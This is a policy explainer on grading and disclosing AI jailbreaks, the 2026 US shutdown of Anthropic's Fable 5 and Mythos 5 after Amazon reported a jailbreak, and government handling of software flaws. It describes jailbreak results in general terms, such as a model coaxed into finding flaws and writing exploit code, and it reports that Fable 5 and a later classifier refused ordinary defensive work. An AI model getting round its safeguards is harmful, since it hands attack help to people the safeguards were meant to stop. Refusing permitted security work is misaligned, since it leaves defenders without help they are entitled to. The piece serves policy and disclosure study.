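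The longer-term proposal is for a clearinghouse to grade reports for every company by the same rules. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

Resilient Cyber favours moving the scale itself to an independent standards group, preferably the software-security organisation OWASP. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Shared control would make it harder for one company to write rules in its own favour, but someone would still have to apply them to each jailbreak.

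CNAS would give the job to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it on four axes:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single reply, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
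- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting help is, with less weight for capabilities that are already available.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

The government would base its response on the grade. It might seek a patch, allow access only to users who have verified their identity or, in the most serious cases, cut off public access. It would also authorise public disclosure.

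These agencies have no product to sell and could compare jailbreaks across companies. But the NSA also has its own uses for secret flaws. Whether an agency or a developer set the grade, a company or researcher who disputed it would need an independent body to appeal to.

### What has changed since July, and what about biology?

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the CJS draft and urged other developers to join the work. In November, the industry's Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Backing from the Forum could spare researchers from using a different scale at each company. But it doesn't settle the dispute over self-grading, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models need grading.

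Biology has no close equivalent of the CJS scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers draw on a biosecurity standard called BioTIER when writing their rubrics. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations and a paper on biosafety thresholds, both from 2025, but these concern what models can do rather than how serious a particular jailbreak is.

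0DIN's score comes closer, with new modules for chemical and biological threats that each rate, from 0 to 100, how much prohibited content a model produces (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). The ratings measure how fully the model answered, but not how much the answer would help someone who already had a textbook.

Independent testers also measure biological safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons. The estimate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2% in November 2026. These estimates help buyers compare models, but they don't show how urgently a developer needs to fix any one jailbreak.

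The cyber scale would need changes before anyone could use it for biology. Assessors can run attack code, but they can't safely make a pathogen to check a model's instructions, so they have to rely more on expert judgement. A cyber score can also fall because the danger has fallen. Finding Log4Shell, for example, is less dangerous today partly because defenders can detect and repair it. But instructions for making a pathogen remain just as harmful once they are available elsewhere, so a low score would be no reason to publish them.

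A detailed public rubric could point attackers to the most dangerous information, as could the test questions in Anthropic's biology bounty. Developers could publish the general criteria and give the full rubric only to vetted experts, including whoever hears appeals.

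## What happened when a jailbreak report led the US government to shut off two models?

In June 2026, US officials thought a jailbreak was serious enough to justify taking Claude Fable 5 off the market, while Anthropic thought it was minor. They had no agreed scale for grading the jailbreak and no independent expert to hear an appeal. The government prevailed because it could threaten criminal penalties. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and a second model, Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

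Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Officials feared that a jailbreak would give anyone using Fable 5 the hacking capabilities of Mythos 5.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | What happened | Who learned of it |
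|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models; AISI announces partial progress on a jailbreak | The public, in general terms |
| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers find a jailbreak and report it | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive raises it with the government | Senior US officials |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, evening | Anthropic announces the order and switches off both models | Customers and the public |
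| 15–16 June | Reuters and Bloomberg report the order's wording | The public |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US institutions use Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then the press |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls; Anthropic publishes test results | The public |

The government knew about Fable 5 before the launch. US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It is less clear whether officials endorsed the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had approved it. The source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had given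 notice several times and nobody had objected.

On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, posted on X that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the post. Within hours, the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked on longer tasks that the model carried out with software tools. The public learned from this that the safeguards had a weakness and roughly how serious it was, but the quoted passages did not include a method that attackers could use. The government's order followed a different report, although SiliconANGLE at first linked it to this post.

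Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of their own and promptly told Anthropic. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials suggested that Jassy tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

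*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback on the model, so it is uncertain whether Amazon volunteered its findings or officials asked for them. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security and that it keeps those conversations private. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but does not report what they said.

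The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration started early that day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon, and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Axios' source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The order came less than five hours after that call, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

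### Officials' account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, gave the fullest official account, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way past the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government acted reluctantly. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass trivial. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

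Anthropic replied that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed the report it believed lay behind the order, and said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and it argued that requiring everyone to recall products over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

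Anthropic said in its statement that it had received no report of a concerning jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's post three days earlier, in which AISI said it had extracted malicious responses. Anthropic may have judged those responses too minor to count, but it didn't explain.

The accounts differ less on what Amodei did. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), the fuller copy of Cai and Haslett's article, reports that he asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him this was a "bad decision". An official could reasonably call Amodei's response a refusal, and Anthropic could reasonably say it was waiting to see the evidence.

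The underlying disagreement was over whether the model should stay on while somebody checked how dangerous it was. Officials wanted it off until Anthropic had fixed it, while Anthropic wanted it on until somebody showed that it was dangerous. There is a decent case for the officials' approach, because a company can switch a hosted model back on but can't undo a cyberattack. The case is much weaker if the model has to stay off until nobody can jailbreak it, which no developer knows how to achieve. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were demanding this.

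Distrust made a compromise harder. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Officials had also approved 111 trusted organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, say the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the NSA already favoured export controls when it looked at Amazon's findings.

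The news site Semafor reported another suspicion about China, but later articles describe it differently. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) says officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Tom's Hardware says they suspected such a group of gaining access to Mythos. The first suspicion would make the jailbreak much more urgent, but the second might be unrelated to it. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

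### What later testing found

Most of the published test results come from Anthropic. On 30 June it confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Its first statement had mentioned the flaws but not the code. People familiar with Amazon's concerns had said such code was the main issue, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams also write such code to understand a flaw and check a repair.

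Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, produced the same demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. The tests don't show how much further the technique could have gone against harder targets, and assessing Sacks's claim would require knowing that.

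Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had used the model as ordinary defenders would. Moussouris is an experienced outside reader, but she got the report from Anthropic.

The closest thing to a government finding came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department that issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This helps Anthropic's case, but the wording is Anthropic's, and the judgement concerns the safeguards as a whole, not Amazon's jailbreak.

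Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but stops more innocent requests during routine coding. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused ordinary defensive work. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the fix did little to hinder attackers and made the product less useful to defenders.

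### The "is informed" letter

The order was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technologies American companies need a licence to send abroad. It normally changes the rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, but an "is informed" letter lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence from now on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

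The US government required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Americans lost access too because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting out everyone.

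The government did not release the letter, but reporters obtained it and Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The letter didn't explain what foreign spies could do with the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

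Lawyers doubted that the law covered the situation. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself. Harvard Law Review points out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reverse-engineer finished software, yet the deemed-export rule exempts it.

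Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if the safeguards couldn't stop those answers, so the legal argument depends on how the disagreement about the jailbreak is resolved.

The first lawsuit ended before a judge resolved the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

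### Who could judge the threat?

A private letter makes sense when the government is worried about one foreign buyer, because publicity would warn that buyer. It makes less sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because people will notice when the product disappears. In this case everyone could see that something had happened, so secrecy hid only the reasons.

Customers needed those reasons to judge whether switching to another Anthropic model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, would make them any safer. Anthropic's other models remained available, but if the weakness was common to all models, as Anthropic said, switching would not remove it. Many customers also had to work out whether they were using the banned models at all. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, told them to trace every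 internal tool that might call either model and to consider blocking or rerouting those tools until the scope of the order became clearer.

Other developers couldn't tell what would bring them a similar letter. An administration official told Axios that rival models weren't a threat because they didn't surpass the standard set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. That standard was based on what a model can do, but the complaint about Fable 5 was that its safeguards had failed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed by Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, expected other companies to wonder whether they would get a letter as soon as someone found a fault in their next model. McGuire said he couldn't judge how serious the jailbreak was, or whether it had needed a fix within half a day.

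Congress was no better informed. On 18 June, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had let Anthropic see the evidence and fix the problem, and what it would take to restore access. They offered to discuss the answers in a classified meeting, so Lutnick could inform them without revealing the technique to attackers.

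The department could have told the public more without helping attackers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that it explain the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. The department could have explained all of this without revealing a working prompt. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, but it isn't clear how many had seen Amazon's findings.

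### What Anthropic promised in return

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 companies and government agencies. The letter also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and didn't explain how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

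On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

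Anthropic's own announcement was more specific about sharing information. It promised to:

- give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government;
- share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently;
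- send officials its reports on malicious activity before it publishes them;
- take part in a government clearinghouse for software flaws, which a June executive order had set up.

It also offered computing power and dedicated staff for joint research, and said it would work with other developers on a voluntary industry standard. The draft severity scale came out of the same effort.

Under these promises, nearly all the information goes from Anthropic to the government. Officials published no promise to show a developer the evidence against its model, give it a set time to respond, or tell customers why a product is no longer available. If another company reported a jailbreak to the White House, Anthropic could again be arguing about a report that officials had described only over the phone.

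### What changes when the government hears about a jailbreak

Amazon told both Anthropic and the government, so the case shows how much a report to the government can change when the developer has also been told. It doesn't show what happens when a finder bypasses the developer. Anthropic had at most two days with Amazon's findings before senior officials heard of them. A software vendor usually has weeks to fix a flaw, and if it misses the deadline, the flaw is made public. In this case, the government shut off two models about a day after officials learned of the problem.

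That leverage could be useful against a developer that ignores reports, but the government couldn't repair the safeguards itself. Rozenshtein warned that export controls might keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model when the company needed them to fix it. The order covered those employees for two weeks.

Someone who reports a vulnerability to a government also loses control over how it is handled. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The government restricted only Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether Jassy expected that. Other companies may hesitate to tell officials about a weakness in their own models or a partner's. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government.

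A finder's motives are another reason to check its report independently. Amazon stood to lose money if its investment suffered, but it also builds its own AI models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the shutdown to a competitor's private report that no independent party had validated. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that could check an urgent claim within 72 hours, order temporary measures and publish its reasons within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring, and the agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats.

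Three days is little time to test a frontier model, but Rasser points out that the agency would only have to check one specific claim about a model it had already examined. Rasser would build the agency on CAISI, which has about 30 staff. Still, if Amazon's report had gone to such an agency on 11 June, the agency would have had an answer by 14 June, and Fable 5 might have stayed online in the meantime.

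The leaked letter doesn't resolve the factual dispute, because it contains no technical evidence. In late July, Rasser still listed the details of Amazon's claims as unclear, along with whether any third party had validated them. Without those details and the NSA's assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown prevented any attacks, or whether officials knew something about China that would justify their haste. They also can't tell how Anthropic would have treated Amazon's report if the government had never seen it. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and still built a fix within 18 days, but by then it needed the government's permission to sell the model.

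## When may a government keep a flaw secret?

US officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak in Fable 5, but governments don't always want flaws fixed, because their spies, police and armed forces use some of them to break into other people's computers. A flaw that gives an intelligence agency a way into a foreign ministry may also leave hospitals at home open to attack. Keeping the flaw secret is like placing it under embargo, except that the vendor doesn't know about it and the secrecy may never end.

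### How the United States decides

Since 2010, the US government has had a procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the interests that agencies have at stake. The process stayed secret until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years and used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the process to show that it favoured disclosure. The office didn't mention that agencies had not followed the process properly from 2010 to 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

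A revised charter, the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), put the National Security Council in charge. The process has five main steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public describes it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say whether the decision would affect their own work.
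3. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it.
5. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw, the board has one business day to decide again.

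The board can also tell only selected organisations, or limit how agencies use the flaw.

The default is to disclose a flaw, with an exception when there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether agencies could get the same results another way. It also considers relations with companies and allies. Katie Moussouris told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for judging these risks. Even Microsoft, where she used to work, struggles to find out which medical devices and banking machines contain a piece of its code.

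Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, although they must tell the board's chair about it. The exemption for purchases is hard to defend. A seller typically wants a non-disclosure agreement when it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exempt flaws are among those that someone else is most likely to have.

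The public can't easily check how well the default works. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws the board had kept secret in earlier years. ODNI didn't say how many flaws the board kept secret, and said that intelligence agencies don't record how many disclosed flaws were patched. Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true of the new submissions in 2023, the board kept only about three of them secret. But that estimate leaves out exempt flaws and those still secret from earlier years.

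The duty to report to Congress is the only part of the process set in law. A president can change the rest, as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has studied the process, told Zero Day that he could "easily imagine" the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it.

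### The case for keeping some flaws

An agency watching a hostile hacking group through a secret flaw may learn about attacks before they happen. If it tells the vendor, the patch ends the surveillance and may alert the group. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, who argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

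The argument for secrecy is strongest when few people outside the target group use the product, or when a patch would do little good. If most owners of an old device will never update it, a patch mainly helps attackers find the flaw. The argument is weakest for widely used software, because secrecy leaves the agency's own country exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The NSA has long tried to distinguish these cases by asking whether "nobody but us" could exploit a flaw, for example because it takes rare skill or enormous computing power.

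### Does a flood of AI-found flaws undo this logic?

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), co-written by Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues that AI will soon find so many flaws that the US must change how it keeps them for offensive operations. As with embargoes, the problem is that others may find the same flaw. AI also makes rare skills more widely available, so fewer flaws are likely to pass the "nobody but us" test. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Google's Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

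The two illustrative rates used earlier for embargoes show how much this matters to a board that reconsiders once a year.

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the next review | Average time an attacker secretly knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5% | 9 days |
| 10% every 30 days | 72% | 159 days |

At the higher rate of 72%, the board would have to reconsider each flaw about every two weeks to keep the risk between reviews at 5%. That rate comes from browser flaws and could be far too high for the flaws that agencies keep, which may be harder to find. But the board can no longer rely on RAND's figures, which predate AI models that can search for flaws.

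The flood can also raise or lower the value of a secret flaw. An agency that can quickly find a replacement loses less by disclosing any one flaw, but if attackers can find replacements just as easily, fixing one flaw does less to protect the public. If vendors use AI to repair most of their code, the few flaws that survive will be worth more to intelligence agencies.

The agency could address this by running widely available AI models on the same software before deciding to keep a flaw secret. If any of them found the flaw, the board would disclose it. This test would cost little and would be better evidence than the agency's opinion of its own skill. The agency would have to repeat it whenever a much better model came out.

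The number of flaws is also a problem. The board disclosed 39 in a year, while Anthropic alone had identified more than 5,000 in open-source software by late November 2026. If the government finds flaws on anything like that scale, agencies can't meet to discuss each one. The government will need to disclose most of them automatically and hold votes only on the few that an agency asks to keep secret. Rapid7, a security company, has also called for updates to the process.

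### A classified test for AI models

The NSA has a second role in deciding what stays secret, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are above a certain threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

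The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether a model it is building is likely to be covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it even to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose some of those partners together. Terms on confidentiality, use and non-disclosure would apply to the government's access.

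The government has good reasons to classify the test questions. Foreign governments could learn from them what the NSA considers difficult, and a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker. Developers need to know what happens after a model crosses the threshold, and customers may want to know whether anyone has tested the product they are buying.

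Yet *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that, as of early November, officials would not release information about the framework. The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* had said it was expected in early August. By then, AI companies were asking for a more consistent approach.

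It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises mandatory licensing, but officials keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. A company can decline to take part, but it has seen that officials can restrict products they distrust.

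Early access also creates an equities problem, because the NSA could have a model that finds software flaws faster than anything on the market for up to a month. The terms on "use" might forbid the NSA from stockpiling the flaws it finds, but the order doesn't require that restriction. Any flaws found this way should go through the VEP like the NSA's other discoveries, unless the agency treated the developer's non-disclosure terms as grounds for an exemption.

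### How Gold Eagle works

The same executive order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. It handles ordinary flaws in code, many of them found with AI, and there is no sign that it accepts reports of jailbreaks.

Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform run by CERT/CC's parent institute. Anyone can send one, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows anonymous reports. Software then checks whether each flaw is real, removes duplicates and ranks the rest before passing the reports to CERT/CC, which may disclose them to vendors. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a team of engineers from government and industry works on the most important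 fixes. Gold Eagle also looks for flaws, using models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and tries to stop participants from searching the same code twice.

Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. It also doesn't replace existing reporting programmes. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says CISA still wants people to use VINCE for traditional reports. Officials haven't named the participating companies.

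A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists what they expected from it. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security firm Corridor, saw no need for it, since private companies were already doing the work and Congress had given the public role to CISA. Moussouris thought it could be valuable if it checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought the checking would be less useful, because people using Mythos and similar models had become much better at filtering out false alarms. He saw more value in the government telling infrastructure operators which flaws matter and what to do about them.

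Lorenc's point fits the government's strengths, because the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and most maintainers don't. But as Moussouris observed, it can coordinate only those who have joined to avoid duplicate searches, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like.

Money may be a bigger constraint. Moussouris said CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months, and a 30-day embargo could run out before the vendor heard about the flaw. Critics also doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to run Gold Eagle, or that researchers trusted it as much as they trust CERT/CC.

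The participants' legal protection was uncertain too. A 2015 law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

### Could flaws sent to Gold Eagle reach government hackers?

No public evidence shows that agencies have used Gold Eagle to collect flaws for attacks. The White House (2026) described only defensive work when it announced the programme. But Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the NSA's director among the clearinghouse's members, and the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. The Pentagon, which includes Cyber Command, also supports the programme.

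Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no published guidance on which confidentiality or data-sharing rules would apply to submitted flaws. Officials were still building a system to distribute flaws to participants without leaks. A researcher therefore could not tell which agencies would see a report.

The VEP's 2017 charter excludes flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure, so the board shouldn't be voting on whether to keep them secret. This protects the eventual disclosure to the vendor, but it doesn't stop an agency that sees the report from using the flaw in the weeks before a patch. With hundreds of reports arriving, some of the flaws would give access to valuable targets. Exploiting a flaw could also reveal it to the target, who might then use it against everyone else.

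The government could settle much of this by publishing a rule that bars agencies from exploiting flaws they learned about through Gold Eagle and bars the NSA's offensive staff from seeing reports of unpatched flaws. The agencies would lose some opportunities, but people who suspect that their reports are being used for attacks will send them elsewhere, and the clearinghouse depends on volunteers. The risk of theft is a separate reason to limit access. Moussouris warned that hackers would rather break into one store of unpatched flaws than into a thousand software projects.

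The defensive side may also be losing influence. Geller reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA is "nowhere to be seen" in the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced in October. Meanwhile, demand for flaws may grow. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed a US programme for private companies to do offensive cyber work, with operating procedures due around 11 October.

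### China's two-day rule

China requires companies that provide network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. This rule is part of the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which three government bodies issued in July 2021 and which took effect that September. The regulations encourage outside researchers to report to the ministry but don't require it. They generally forbid researchers to publish before the vendor has a fix, and ban them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's own vendor.

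As in ordinary coordinated disclosure, the vendor hears about the flaw and has to fix it. But the government learns about it too, usually well before users have a patch. If a repair takes 30 days, officials may know about the flaw for four weeks while users remain exposed. The restriction on foreign recipients also makes it hard for a Chinese researcher to warn a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC, or a foreign company that uses the vendor's code in its product.

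The Log4Shell case shows how seriously the ministry takes early notice. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed coordinated disclosure practice by reporting the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry learned of the flaw from others in December and suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

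There is suggestive evidence that Chinese intelligence uses these reports. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, traced how the ministry shares reports with other organisations and found that the reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign hacking operations. Their finding does not show which flaws agencies used. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* linked a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-day flaws to the first year of the rules. This evidence is weaker, since better detection or more investment in hacking could also explain the rise.

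Because China collects flaws by law, each flaw that the United States keeps secret is riskier for it. If a Chinese company finds a flaw that the NSA is keeping, a Chinese ministry may learn of it within two days, while the American vendor still knows nothing. Some American officials may instead see the Chinese law as a reason to keep more flaws, to match their rival. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that notes AI-enabled flaw-finding in both countries and calls for national and international coordination of disclosure.

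### Could a similar board handle jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities?

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process was designed for flaws that a vendor can patch. Officials use it mainly to weigh what the government gains from using a flaw against what the public gains from a fix, and that comparison makes sense for only some AI findings.

| Finding | Why an agency might want secrecy | Who could act if told |
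|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of an American company's model | To get help the company refuses to give, or to watch who else uses the jailbreak | That company and other developers |
| Flaw that lets outsiders hijack an AI agent | To spy on targets who use the agent | The vendor and its customers |
| Dangerous capability | To use it first, or to avoid pointing attackers to the model | Defenders, regulators and the developer |

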